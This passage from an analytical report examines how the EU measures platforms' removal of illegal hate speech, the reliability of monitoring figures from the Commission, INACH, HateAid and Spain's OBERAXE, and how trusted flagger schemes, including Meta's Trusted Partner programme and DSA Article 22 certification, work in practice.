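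The companies and the Commission spent 2023 and part of 2024 rewriting the code to fit the Digital Services Act. Michalon reports that the organisations that ran the tests asked to take part but received no invitation, although the Act lists civil society among those who should help draw up such codes. In January 2025 the revised code became part of the Act's framework, with 12 services as signatories. Independent auditors now check every year whether the largest of them comply, and following the code can count as a way of reducing risk under the Act, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025) and its later notice on the results.

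The first exercise under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, and platforms removed 60.6 per cent of the items and reviewed 57.7 per cent of the notices within 24 hours. Szczepanski (2026), in *Online Hate Moderation*, called this a slight decline from roughly 64 per cent in 2022. But the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) rules out that comparison because the method changed significantly.

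Two of the changes show in the results. The exercise now tests the reporting route that the Digital Services Act requires, which did not exist in 2022 and can take much more work to use. In a later test, reporting a threat on Facebook by this route took at least 15 clicks, compared with five for an ordinary complaint under Facebook's own rules. The companies could also classify notices as disputed or as errors, and every tested platform except X put a significant share of its notices in those categories. Many of the errors occurred because reporters used the wrong channel. TikTok received 362 notices, of which only 241 counted as valid.

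Setting aside a third of the notices can greatly change a removal rate. Suppose a platform removes 60 of 100 reported items and then has 30 of the other 40 declared invalid. Its removal rate rises from 60 per cent to 86 per cent (60 of 70), though it has taken down no more posts.

The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), an umbrella group of anti-hate organisations founded in 2002, coordinated the reporting for the 2025 exercise and published its own count, which covers more than 2,000 cases from the organisations it worked with. Because this count comes from the same exercise, it cannot independently confirm the Commission's.

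| Platform | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a priority report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Facebook | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| X | 53% | 52.6% |
| Instagram | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| YouTube | 26.9% | No results |

In the Commission's results, TikTok removed 67.7 per cent of the content reported through ordinary channels and 83.8 per cent of the content reported through priority ones. INACH's figures for the same six weeks are 6 and 17 percentage points lower, respectively. The two counts cover different sets of notices, and INACH may have counted some that TikTok had ruled out.

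YouTube went from the best result in 2022 to the worst in INACH's count. Some of that drop may come from its reporting process rather than its reviewers' judgement. For 74 per cent of notices to YouTube, the organisations saw no sign of any assessment, and YouTube often replied by email asking for more evidence.

INACH found the 2025 results considerably better than those of 2024. But the Commission had called off its own tests in 2023 and 2024, during the negotiations, and invited INACH to run "shadow" tests instead, which the companies were less likely to know about. The platforms expected the 2025 test but probably not the 2024 one, so they may have tried harder in 2025 without improving their usual moderation.

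### HateAid's test of the whole complaints process

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people abused online, tested what happens when a user contests a platform's refusal to act on a report. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 items to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Lawyers had judged each item very likely illegal. When a platform refused to act, HateAid complained to the platform, and in 50 cases it then went to an out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the companies.

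According to HateAid's *Rights without reach*, platforms removed 44 per cent of items after a simple report in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. They reversed 24 per cent of the decisions that HateAid challenged by complaint in 2024, but only 7.2 per cent in 2025. After HateAid had used every available remedy, 43 per cent of the items were still online.

Facebook's removal rate after a simple report fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The fall came after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, though the law on incitement and insult had not changed. HateAid gives examples of abuse that Facebook removed in 2024 and similar abuse that it left up a year later. The test covered 301 items across five platforms and two years, or about 30 per platform per year, so chance could account for some of even this fall. HateAid says its results are not representative.

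X removed 67 per cent of the content after a simple report, more than any other platform and well above the 53 per cent in INACH's test. X may handle German cases better, or the lawyers may have picked clearer ones. YouTube came last in both tests.

### A monthly count in Spain

The Spanish Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia (OBERAXE), part of the country's migration ministry, searches social media for hate speech all year round, reports a selection of it to the platforms and publishes a monthly bulletin. It also took part in the EU exercises.

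The observatory detected 64,625 items in October 2026, a third fewer than in September, according to Zahinos Gonzalez's *Los mensajes de odio en redes bajan un 33 % en octubre* (2026). This count, its most recent, has little to do with removal, and such totals move with events. The figure for December 2025 was 28,978, the lowest of that year, and the Ministerio de Inclusión presented it as evidence that its working group with the platforms was effective, in *La monitorización del OBERAXE logra con las plataformas un nuevo hito* (2026). By September 2026 the figure was more than three times as high.

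The removal rates in OBERAXE's bulletins are easy to misread. For May 2026, its *Boletín mensual de monitorización del discurso de odio* (2026) shows 53 per cent of items removed through the priority channel, 8 per cent removed within a day of an ordinary report, 4 per cent removed within a week of one, and 35 per cent still online. These figures add up to 100, so each is a share of all the items that the observatory notified. El Derecho's *El Observatorio Español del Racismo y la Xenofobia detecta más de 40.000* (2026) mistakenly presented the equivalent June figures as the success rates of the two channels, giving 51 per cent for the priority channel and 10 per cent for ordinary reports, which together made up 12 per cent in May.

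The observatory's report for 2024 confirms this. Platforms removed 1,010 items, 272 after an ordinary report and 738 after a priority report, or 9 and 26 per cent respectively of everything notified (OBERAXE, 2025).

Each channel's real success rate depends on the order in which the observatory reports items. If it first reports every item as an ordinary user and sends only the failures through the priority channel, as in the EU exercise, ordinary reports in May would have led to the removal of 12 items in every 100. The priority channel would have received the other 88 and led to the removal of 53, a success rate of 60 per cent. If the observatory divides its items between the channels in another way, nobody can work out the rates from the bulletin.

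### Why the two channels are hard to compare

Published results conflict on how much better priority reports do than ordinary ones, which matters to organisations deciding whether to join a voluntary flagger scheme. In the EU exercise, the removal rate for priority reports was 13.5 percentage points higher than for ordinary ones in 2021 and 25.4 points higher in 2022, which the Commission took as a sign of a growing difference in treatment. INACH found the opposite for Facebook and Instagram in 2025. That count left out data from the Slovak group digiQ for administrative reasons. Platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content digiQ reported through expert channels, according to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.

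The problem is that organisations often used the priority channel for posts they had already reported anonymously, typically when the platform had not replied and the post was still up, according to the Commission's notes on method. The easy cases had therefore already been removed before organisations turned to the priority channel.

In an invented example, an organisation finds 100 illegal posts. Half are blatant and half depend on slang or context. Reviewers of ordinary reports remove 80 per cent of the blatant posts and 20 per cent of the others, while priority reviewers remove 90 and 40 per cent. The organisation reports every post through the ordinary channel, then sends any that are not removed to the priority channel.

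| Report | Blatant posts removed | Context-dependent posts removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary channel, first attempt | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |
| Priority channel, failures only | 9 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 50% |
| Priority channel, had it received all 100 first | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65% |

The priority channel would have removed 15 more posts in 100 than the ordinary one if both had received the same posts, but the first two rows make it look useless. If priority reviewers had been only as strict as ordinary ones, they would have removed 8 of the 10 blatant posts and 8 of the other 40, or 32 per cent, and their channel would have looked much worse than the ordinary one.

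This could explain INACH's low figures for Facebook and Instagram. The figures could also mean that Meta had stopped paying much attention to its partners. INACH notes that its organisations used three routes, which made their experiences hard to compare, and its published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Other biases make the priority channel look better than it is. A second report also leads to a second review, which is enough on its own to get some posts removed. HateAid had no priority channel in most of its test, yet almost a quarter of its complaints succeeded in 2024. Organisations may also send their most serious cases straight to the priority channel. However, the Commission's factsheets don't explain whether a post that an organisation reported twice counted once or twice. If it counted only under the last channel used, the ordinary channel's results would leave out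 its failures, and ordinary reporting would look better than it was.

The Spanish figures are the most favourable to priority reporting. If the observatory uses the priority channel only for posts that ordinary reports failed to remove, platforms remove most of these harder cases once they are reported through it. A second ordinary report would be unlikely to do as well, since the first succeeds about one time in eight. But the sender is a government ministry, and platforms may respond more readily to a ministry than to a small charity.

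Organisations could settle the question by randomly choosing which channel to send each post to first, so that both receive about the same mix of easy and hard cases.

### What a removal rate leaves out

A removal rate assumes that the reporters' judgement is correct, which nobody has established. Courts decide what is illegal, but few of the reported posts reach one. In 2022 the organisations passed 176 cases to the police or other authorities, out of more than 3,600 notices. Facebook told the Commission that it disagreed with the reporters about 15.5 per cent of the items they sent, Instagram about 16.4 per cent and YouTube about 3 per cent. Facebook had left 30.9 per cent online, so if it was right about the items it disputed, about half of what it left online did not need to be removed.

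Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body, also often disagreed with the platforms. In the year to March 2026 it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70 per cent of them (Euronews 2026). The people who appeal are those most convinced that the platform was wrong, and the centre applies the platforms' own rules rather than national law, so 70 per cent is not an error rate for moderation in general.

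The reporters also choose which posts to report. The Commission warned that its figures were not statistically representative, and the mix of posts changes with the organisations taking part. More LGBTQ+ organisations took part in 2025, which INACH thought might explain why anti-LGBTQ+ hatred featured more in the results. Language also affects the results. Platforms removed none of the Maltese text or video that INACH's reporters sent them, even when the reporters supplied translations, so the average removal rate for Europe depends partly on how many notices come from Malta.

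The test also could not measure how often platforms removed lawful posts, because the organisations reported only posts that they believed to be illegal. A platform that deleted everything reported to it would have scored 100 per cent. Yet in 2020 the Commission wrote that the 71 per cent removal rate showed that platforms were respecting freedom of expression and avoiding the removal of content that might not qualify as hate speech. To find out how often platforms remove too much, testers would also have to report some lawful posts, such as a news clip or a historian's photograph, and count how many were removed. The Syrian Archive and others who had lost footage to automated removal would have learned more from that count than from the Commission's figure.

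Removal is sometimes only partial. INACH's partners in Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands found that X often hid a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere, and that Meta often reduced a post's visibility without deleting it.

### When the companies know they are being tested

The Commission told the companies roughly when a test would take place, but not the exact dates. They could also notice a sudden burst of reports from the same few organisations. One person whom Michalon interviewed in 2019 said of the test weeks, "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays". A Commission official conceded that the companies probably knew when tests were under way but denied that this changed how they treated hate speech.

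The organisations doubted this, so they ran their own tests at other times. A project called sCAN, which the French anti-racism group Licra coordinated, ran two such tests in 2019 and 2020. Michalon compared sCAN's data from the official and unannounced rounds and found that, with few exceptions, platforms removed more within 24 hours during the official ones. Licra and INACH began another series in 2021, testing in five countries at a time, and again the companies mostly did worse when the Commission was not testing them. Instagram did better, which INACH's researchers attributed to it having more reviewers in those countries.

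The comparison is imperfect because the unannounced tests covered fewer countries, at different times, with different posts. Results can vary enormously between countries. In one shadow test, platforms assessed 98 per cent of the reports from Estonia and Slovakia and 2 per cent of those from Romania. But separate projects found the gap, and the people collecting the data believed it was real. Michalon surveyed them in 2019 and 2022, and both times they gave the official results an average of about 2.7 out of 5 for how accurately they represented the platforms' normal behaviour.

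### Why results rose and then slipped

Much of the early improvement came quickly. Facebook removed 28.3 per cent of reported items in the first round and 66.5 per cent in the second, about six months later. Such a fast change suggests that Facebook set up a process for handling these notices, perhaps because it now knew that someone would publish the results. The platforms also faced other pressures in this period, including the German government's own tests. The reporters changed too, as new organisations joined and INACH trained them.

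The fall after 2020 came mainly from Facebook, which went from 87.6 to 70.2 per cent, and YouTube, which went from 79.7 to 58.8. Instagram and Twitter improved in the same round. A group of organisations that ran shadow tests in five countries thought that the pandemic, and the false information that came with it, had distracted the platforms from hate speech. The companies may also have had less reason to do well in the tests. Until December 2020 they could hope that good results under a voluntary code would make legislation unnecessary. That month the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, so when the next test began in March 2021, a law was coming however well they scored. This second explanation is a guess based on the dates.

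The series has no untested platform or country for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of measurement from everything else that happened between 2016 and 2022. The shadow tests are better evidence of that effect. If platforms do more when they expect a test, then testing changes what they do, though perhaps for only six weeks a year.

Regular public testing was not enough to keep the platforms' performance up. In January 2023 INACH and 21 other organisations began a two-year project called SafeNet, which reported posts continuously and published results every two or three months. Most of the companies fell well short of their promises under the code. In one of the later fact sheets, covering 14,006 cases, INACH concluded that reporting was getting slower and that platforms were removing less.

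In Spain, platforms removed 35 per cent of the items that the observatory reported to them in 2024 and 62 per cent in December 2025. OBERAXE's *Boletín mensual de monitorización del discurso de odio* (2026) gives a figure of 70 per cent for July 2026. The observatory selects the items and may have become better at choosing ones that platforms will remove. Unlike SafeNet's organisations, it also meets TikTok, Google and Meta as a government body, most recently in May 2026 for the third time, according to Ministerio de Inclusión's *Las plataformas ya retiran de las redes sociales el 62%* (2026). If the improvement is real, it may owe as much to those meetings as to the published numbers.

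The organisations in the EU exercise benefited from it even when they distrusted the results. About two thirds of those Michalon surveyed thought the code had significantly or considerably developed their relations with the platforms. One had struggled to recover its priority status at Instagram until the code made this possible. After TikTok signed the code in 2020, it approached the organisations that took part in the tests and offered them priority status.

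## Trusted flagger programmes in official figures and in participants' accounts

Companies first offered priority reporting to organisations they chose, as TikTok did with the groups testing it. The Digital Services Act has since made priority reporting a right for some organisations. Companies and regulators describe both arrangements by counting notices and days, while the people who send the notices talk about unpaid work and months without a reply.

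### Voluntary schemes

In May 2026 the European Commission released its *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), which counted 47 voluntary flagger schemes. Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society organisations 12 and governmental bodies four, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. They most often covered intellectual property, the protection of minors and online violence against women. The study drew on documents and interviews, so it may have missed unadvertised schemes.

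YouTube has one of the better documented schemes. *On "Trusted" Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) reports that it admitted individuals, government agencies and non-governmental organisations with proven expertise in a subject that YouTube's rules cover, such as child safety. Members could report many videos at once, had their reports reviewed first, could see what YouTube decided and could discuss policy with its staff. They reported breaches of YouTube's own rules, not of national law, and their reports still went through the normal review. They signed non-disclosure agreements. YouTube did not publish who the members were, how many there were, how much they reported or how much of it was removed, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the scheme worked.

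Meta's Trusted Partner programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries in February 2023, according to Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023). Members range from small groups in war zones to international human rights organisations, and Meta doesn't pay them. They report death threats, incitement, hacked accounts and people who impersonate activists, and they ask Meta to restore accounts it has closed by mistake. Some of Meta's rules depend on partners' judgement in a way that they don't depend on ordinary users' complaints. Under its policy on misinformation and harm, for example, Meta can remove a post it would otherwise allow if partners judge that a claim in it is false and could soon get someone hurt.

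Most hotlines that deal with images of child sexual abuse are linked through a network called INHOPE. When an analyst at one of these hotlines judges that an image is illegal, the hotline reports it to the police and the platform, and a fingerprint of the image goes into shared databases. Platforms compare new uploads with the databases and block any match, so one correct notice also stops later copies. This works because such images are illegal almost everywhere, whatever the caption. It would not work for the Syrian Archive's war footage, whose meaning depends on who posted it and why.

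### What Article 22 adds

Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, an organisation applies for trusted flagger status to its Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that oversees the Act. It must show that it is expert in finding a particular kind of illegal content, independent of the platforms, and careful, accurate and objective in its notices. All platforms that the article covers must recognise the status, wherever in the EU the regulator is. The platform still decides whether content is illegal, but it must give priority to notices within the flagger's certified field and decide on them "without undue delay", which the Act doesn't define in hours.

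Each trusted flagger must publish a report on its notices every year. If a flagger's notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported, the regulator can suspend or withdraw its trusted flagger status.

Certification gives priority only to reports of illegal content, which is a serious limit for cultural institutions. A false but sentimental AI-generated picture of prisoners embracing their liberators usually breaks no law, so certification would not help the German memorials get their reports of it handled first. They would need a voluntary scheme or a platform rule.

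Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, counted 16 trusted flaggers in January 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, reports 90 by 6 November 2026, in 22 of the EU's 27 member states. They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders, private anti-piracy firms and a few financial supervisors that report scams. The Irish regulator, for example, certified the country's central bank and later added the Jewish Representative Council of Ireland, a music rights organisation and an internet hotline (Telecompaper, *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*).

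Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, quotes the Commission's estimate that trusted flaggers send about 0.1 per cent of all notices to the very large platforms. The Commission responds that their notices are unusually good. They may be, but so few notices can't do much to change what most users see, even if the platforms act on all of them.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 22 on 29 May 2026, the same day as the study. They recommend a common application form and a detailed template for annual reports, and explain when regulators should withdraw trusted flagger status. They also advise platforms to treat a flagger's notice as a reason to review content rather than remove it. The Commission promised a final version in the second half of the year (*Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026). The guidelines were still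 a draft in mid-November, and the final version will not be binding.

### Meta's figures

The most detailed official figures cover Meta's voluntary scheme, and they became public because of a case from Haiti. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member, with someone calling for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review difficult moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke the rules but held that, after such a long delay, Meta should have left it up as news. The Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and how well it responded to its partners, and Meta published the results in February 2025.

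Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) compares the second quarters of 2022 and 2024.

| Worldwide | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces referred to the policy team | Over 40 | Over 600 |

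Partners were reporting four times as much, and Meta was responding a little faster. Meta attributes the faster responses to training for partners, better tools and smoother procedures, and the extra volume partly to the programme's expansion and partly to the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Gaza.

The last row is the best sign that partners affect more than individual posts. Meta's operations staff refer an item to the policy team, which writes the rules, when they are unsure whether it breaks them or need to know whether it could lead to violence. Referrals rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2 per cent of reported items. Meta says such reports can lead to rule changes, but gives no examples.

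Meta presents the figures as measures of effectiveness as well as speed, but none of them measures how often it agreed with the partner. A programme that rejected every report within a day would have done better than Meta on both measures of speed. The median covers the time from when Meta receives a case to when it sends a final response, so it leaves out cases that never get one. Both quarters also fall before January 2025, when Meta loosened its moderation, so the figures don't cover how partners have fared since.

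### What partners told Internews

Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media in about 100 countries, has been one of Meta's partners since at least 2018. It had complained to the company regularly about the programme since 2019, and in 2021 it proposed a joint review. Meta agreed but pulled out the following year. Internews went ahead without Meta and gathered the views of 24 partners through interviews, surveys and informal conversations.

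Nearly all the partners Internews interviewed had waited more than a month for a reply at least once, and more than a third had waited several months. The longest waits were about eight months. Almost every partner had also sent reports that received only an automatic acknowledgement. On 21 June 2022, Internews itself reported posts that it considered hate speech and incitement against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later, on 8 February 2023, that the posts broke no rules.

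These delays matter because every interviewee with experience of reporting had used the channel for something they believed would soon lead to harm. Meta hadn't designed it for emergencies, but offered them no other channel for those. Two partners had given up reporting. Others got much better service by messaging someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal, or by copying that person into the report. The new or remote organisations that the programme was meant to help are the least likely to know anyone at Meta.

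Ukraine was the exception, but only after the Russian invasion in 2022. Partners there then usually heard back within 24 hours about content they wanted removed, and within 48 to 72 hours about harder cases such as official pages that occupying forces had taken over. In Ethiopia, partners who sent similar reports during and after the war in Tigray waited weeks or months. Internews concluded that Meta could answer quickly anywhere if it assigned enough staff. The contrast supports that conclusion because the same company ran the same channel in both countries, although Ukrainian partners may also have had advantages that the interviews did not reveal, such as more reviewers who already spoke the language.

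The 24 partners are about 5 per cent of the total and not a random sample. Meta keeps its list of partners confidential for their safety and declined to tell them about the review, so Internews could approach only organisations it already knew. Partners with a grievance were probably keener to talk, and Internews had a grievance of its own. It kept all its sources anonymous, so nobody can check their accounts against Meta's records. The review can establish that very long delays happened in several regions and to many of the people interviewed, but not how common they were among all partners.

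### How a one-day median and a 232-day wait can both be true

Internews sent its report in June 2022, in the same quarter for which Meta gives a median of 1.02 days. Internews's account and Meta's figure could both be accurate. The median means that half the cases took 1.02 days or less, and it would be the same whether the slowest third took a week, a month or a year.

Suppose Meta receives 100 cases, 70 from countries where it answers in one day and 30 from countries where it takes 90 days. The median wait is one day, and Meta resolves 70 per cent of cases within five days, almost exactly its real figure for 2022. But the average wait is nearly 28 days, and partners in the slower countries have never had a quick reply. Meta's regional breakdown wouldn't show this, because its regions are whole continents, with Ethiopia grouped with Egypt and South Africa, and Ukraine with France.

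Rare delays can also affect most partners. If one report in ten takes more than a month, and delays occur at random, a partner that sends 20 reports has an 88 per cent chance of at least one such wait. Twenty reports is not many, since Meta's total for the quarter averages about 25 items per partner. Nearly all of Internews' interviewees recall a wait of over a month, but that doesn't mean most reports took that long.

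The share of cases that took more than five days fell from 31 per cent in 2022 to 19 per cent in 2024, but the number of reported items rose from 11,800 to 49,200. If every reported item were a case of its own, the number of slow cases would have multiplied by about two and a half, from about 3,700 to about 9,300.

That calculation treats each piece of content as a separate case. Meta counts volume in pieces of content and speed in cases, and one case can include many pieces, so both totals of slow cases are too high. The number of slow cases still rose if the average case was the same size in both quarters. The increase would disappear only if the average case had grown to more than about two and a half times its earlier size, which is possible if Meta's training taught partners to report whole networks of accounts at once. Meta could settle the question by publishing the number of cases.

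Meta could also publish the time within which it resolves 95 per cent of reports, which would show the long delays that a median hides. Before the 2023 review, Internews asked Meta for data on average response times, and Meta declined. It released the figures for 2022 only after the Oversight Board asked it to assess its performance. Partners had little means of holding Meta to account, and even the Board got summary figures that Meta chose.

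### What certification costs

Article 22 was supposed to replace this dependence on a company's goodwill with a legal right. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) reports on the experience of the first organisations to hold that right. In October 2025 the researchers wrote to all 46 trusted flaggers then on the public list and interviewed representatives of seven, whose fields ranged from consumer fraud to hate speech. Five of the seven organisations then joined an online workshop, where nobody disputed the researchers' main themes.

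One organisation spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time applying for trusted flagger certification, which requires financial records and evidence of legal and language skills. Certification came with no funding. At several organisations, staff did the flagging on top of their other duties, and one interviewee knew of groups that had decided not to apply because nobody would pay them.

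Each notice also takes longer than an outsider might expect. The flagger finds a post, works out which law it breaks, saves evidence in case the post disappears, writes the report and logs the time. It then records when the platform confirmed receipt, what the platform decided and when, because it needs all of this for its annual report. Every platform has its own form. One sent a link that worked for an hour and accepted ten web addresses at a time. Meta, which used to take reports by email, accepted 20, so an organisation that found 400 posts from one fraud network would have to send Meta 20 reports and follow up each of them. One interviewee thought the platforms made the work hard on purpose, because the flaggers were removing content that earned the platforms money.

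It is hard to know whether that suspicion is fair, because the researchers did not speak to the platforms, and a company building a new legal process may make a clumsy form without intending to. The forms may become less clumsy. The European Commission has secured commitments from Meta to give EU users easily accessible ways of reporting illegal content (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*), and trusted flaggers would gain if Meta simplified their portal too.

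The official record seems to miss some of what flaggers do. Platforms have to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public EU database, which should make it possible to count how often a trusted flagger's notice led to action. When the researchers showed interviewees the database's figures, one said their organisation had sent tens of reports, of which perhaps fewer than ten appeared there. Flaggers suspected that platforms were removing the content under their own terms of service and recording the removals that way. At the workshop, some said they got round the limit on web addresses by typing extra ones into a comment box, and worried that those addresses never reached the records.

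Platforms also apply their own rules when the flagger has cited a law. One flagger reported content as illegal under specific laws and was told that it did not break the platform's terms of service. The reply did not address whether the content was illegal, which suggests that reviewers were treating certified notices much like any others and not reading the legal argument.

Workshop participants also couldn't agree on how to measure priority. Some would measure from when the flagger submits a notice, others from when the platform acknowledges it. If a platform takes a week to acknowledge a notice and an hour to act on it, the first method gives a week and an hour, and the second gives an hour. Without a common definition, a regulator can hardly prove that a platform has broken its duty to treat flaggers' notices first.

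Sekwenz and colleagues still conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often. They base this on what flaggers told them and did not compare notices sent with and without the status. Success also varied by subject. An interviewee who dealt with intellectual property infringements reported a very high success rate and said such cases were more black and white than political content. Seven of the 46 organisations took part, a larger share than Internews reached, but the researchers sent only one invitation and no reminders. The study would understate the burden if overstretched organisations did not answer, and overstate it if organisations with nothing to complain about did not.

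The draft guidelines address several of these complaints. They tell regulators not to make applications too long or burdensome, and they recommend that platforms' statements of reasons show when a trusted flagger prompted a decision. They may also be more lenient about funding than some regulators have been. An interviewee said applicants had to prove they received little or no money from platforms, but the draft, as Euroconsumers quotes it, says such support is "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. That would help poor organisations afford the work, but it would leave some of them dependent on the companies they report to.

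### The censorship objection

Critics object to more than how flagging is administered. Appelman and Leerssen divide the arguments about voluntary and certified flaggers into three accounts. The first is that flaggers bring in expertise and represent people whom moderators would otherwise overlook. The second is that flagging lets governments and private interests steer moderation without accountability. The third is that flagging is a performance that makes companies look inclusive while they keep all the control.

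Supporters of the expertise account argue that people who suffer attacks online are the best at recognising them, as Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* puts it. Meta's growing number of referrals to its policy team fits this account, since partners seem to be finding cases that its rules had not foreseen. Local groups also fit it, since they can tell Meta what a phrase means in a language its software handles badly. But only groups that can pay for staff get to represent anyone. Sekwenz and colleagues fear that a community without a flagger will now be worse off in one respect, because everyone will assume that the Act already protects it.

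The evidence on private interests comes mostly from copyright. Van de Kerkhof cites a 2017 study by Urban and colleagues, which found that platforms removed significantly more material when rights holders used privileged channels, often without much review, a practice scholars call rubber-stamping. Well before the first certifications, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, urged regulators in its *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) not to certify rights holders, citing the industry's long history of false claims and its commercial interest in quick removal. Regulators certified them anyway. Defenders usually argue that a pirated film is plainly illegal, so an honest flagger should expect a high removal rate. But careless review can also produce a high removal rate, a problem that also affects the EU's monitoring exercises.

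Van de Kerkhof also presents evidence against the objection. Under an earlier German law, platforms removed 18 per cent of what specialist complaint bodies reported and 14 per cent of what individuals reported. The gap should have been far wider if platforms were rubber-stamping the specialists' reports. However, as Appelman and Leerssen point out, the German law gave these bodies no priority and no special channel, and Google admitted that it couldn't check whether a user who claimed to be a complaint body was one. The figures show that an expert's name on a notice made little difference to whether platforms removed the content, but they are very weak evidence of what happens when a law obliges platforms to give experts' notices priority.

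Government flaggers raise a more serious problem, because they can get lawful speech removed without going to a judge. Britain set up a police unit in 2010 to report terrorist content to platforms, and other governments followed. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported 26,262 items in 2019. These units mostly report breaches of a company's terms of service, which often forbid more than the law does. Since the company formally makes the decision, the person whose post is removed has nobody in government to sue.

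Courts outside the EU have struggled with this. Israel's Supreme Court considered a complaint that police reports to platforms had suppressed Palestinian speech. It held that such reports are acts of state and need a legal basis, but that they don't directly violate free expression as long as the platform decides for itself whether to act on them. The claimants had no evidence of what the platforms had done with the reports, because neither the police nor the platforms published it. The US Supreme Court dismissed a similar case over Covid-19 posts because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

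Platforms do refuse some requests. When the Dutch interior ministry reported election disinformation to Facebook on behalf of municipalities, the company did not remove it. But it did restore blocked accounts and posts when the ministry asked, including accounts of government officials. The published sample of five requests is too small to show a pattern, but it suggests that a company may resist a government over a contested claim and still do it favours.

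The draft guidelines partly answer the objection. Paragraph 31 advises regulators not to certify any authority that can order platforms to remove illegal content, because a platform might mistake its notices for orders. It makes an exception for a department that lacks this power and has enough autonomy from the rest of the authority. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* welcomes the principle but calls the exception too vague. It also notes that a police unit with no power to issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. The initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, wants regulators to exclude police altogether and make other government bodies reapply every two years. Certification has no end date under the draft, although Ireland grants it for three years.

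On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts about migration and smuggling and apply to become a trusted flagger. No EU agency or police body has that status now. Under the proposal, Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or to demand information about users. In Gullo (2026), *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, EFF announced that it and 27 other organisations wanted the Commission to withdraw the plan. They argue in a letter that platforms would inevitably treat Frontex's notices as removal orders.

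The critics have a strong case because paragraph 31 exists to prevent confusion. The Commission can reply that the paragraph, read literally, doesn't apply, since Frontex would only ask for orders and national authorities would decide. But a moderator who knows that Frontex can go to a national authority the next day has a reason to agree with it today. The proposal also covers disinformation, much of which is legal, and trusted flaggers shouldn't report legal content.

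Flaggers' accounts partly support the claim that flagging is only a performance. An interviewee in the 2026 study felt that platforms were handing over responsibility for content that earned them huge profits. The non-disclosure agreements, missing statistics and unanswered emails fit that view. But if flagging were only a performance, platforms would not have replied within three days in Ukraine, and flaggers whose notices achieved nothing would have less reason to spend so many hours on them.

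Critics say that trusted flagger programmes give flaggers too much power, and also that they give flaggers none. Both complaints can be right about different flaggers. Dutch municipalities could not get through to the platforms, so the ministry did it for them. Anti-piracy firms have clear cases and lawyers, and they report high success. Groups in Ethiopia had neither a government behind them nor anyone at Meta to message. The evidence is still a handful of cases, but if the pattern is general, priority channels mostly increase the influence of organisations that already had some.

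Certification might correct this a little, because a regulator chooses the flaggers and a small charity's notices carry the same legal priority as a central bank's. It doesn't help groups outside the EU. A human rights group in Addis Ababa, for example, has no European regulator to apply to and depends on a channel that Meta runs by choice and can close. In July 2026, EFF and the free expression group ARTICLE 19 asked the Commission to make sure that the new system would not displace the older voluntary partnerships, which include organisations that can't become trusted flaggers.

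## Campaigns, boycotts and advisory councils compared before and after

Organisations that get no result from a reporting channel can go public, and some also accept seats on panels that advise the companies. Judging whether such pressure worked means dating the pressure and the change, looking for other causes, and checking whether the change lasted. A campaign cannot have caused a decision that came before it. Even when the decision came afterwards, the dates rarely prove that the campaign caused it, because a company in trouble with campaigners is usually also in trouble with journalists, politicians and its own staff, often in the same week.

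### The letter from Myanmar

In September 2017, while Myanmar's army was committing atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, chain messages spread across the country on Facebook Messenger. Some told Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and others warned Muslims about militant Buddhists. *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology* (Roose and Mozur, 2018) reports that Zuckerberg later cited the episode in an interview as a success for Facebook's systems.

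Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter of 5 April 2018 that they had found the messages themselves and emailed them to Facebook, after it had apparently missed them for three days. "We believe your system, in this case, was us," they wrote. They asked for more moderators, openness about results, and access to Facebook's engineers and data staff as well as its policy team.

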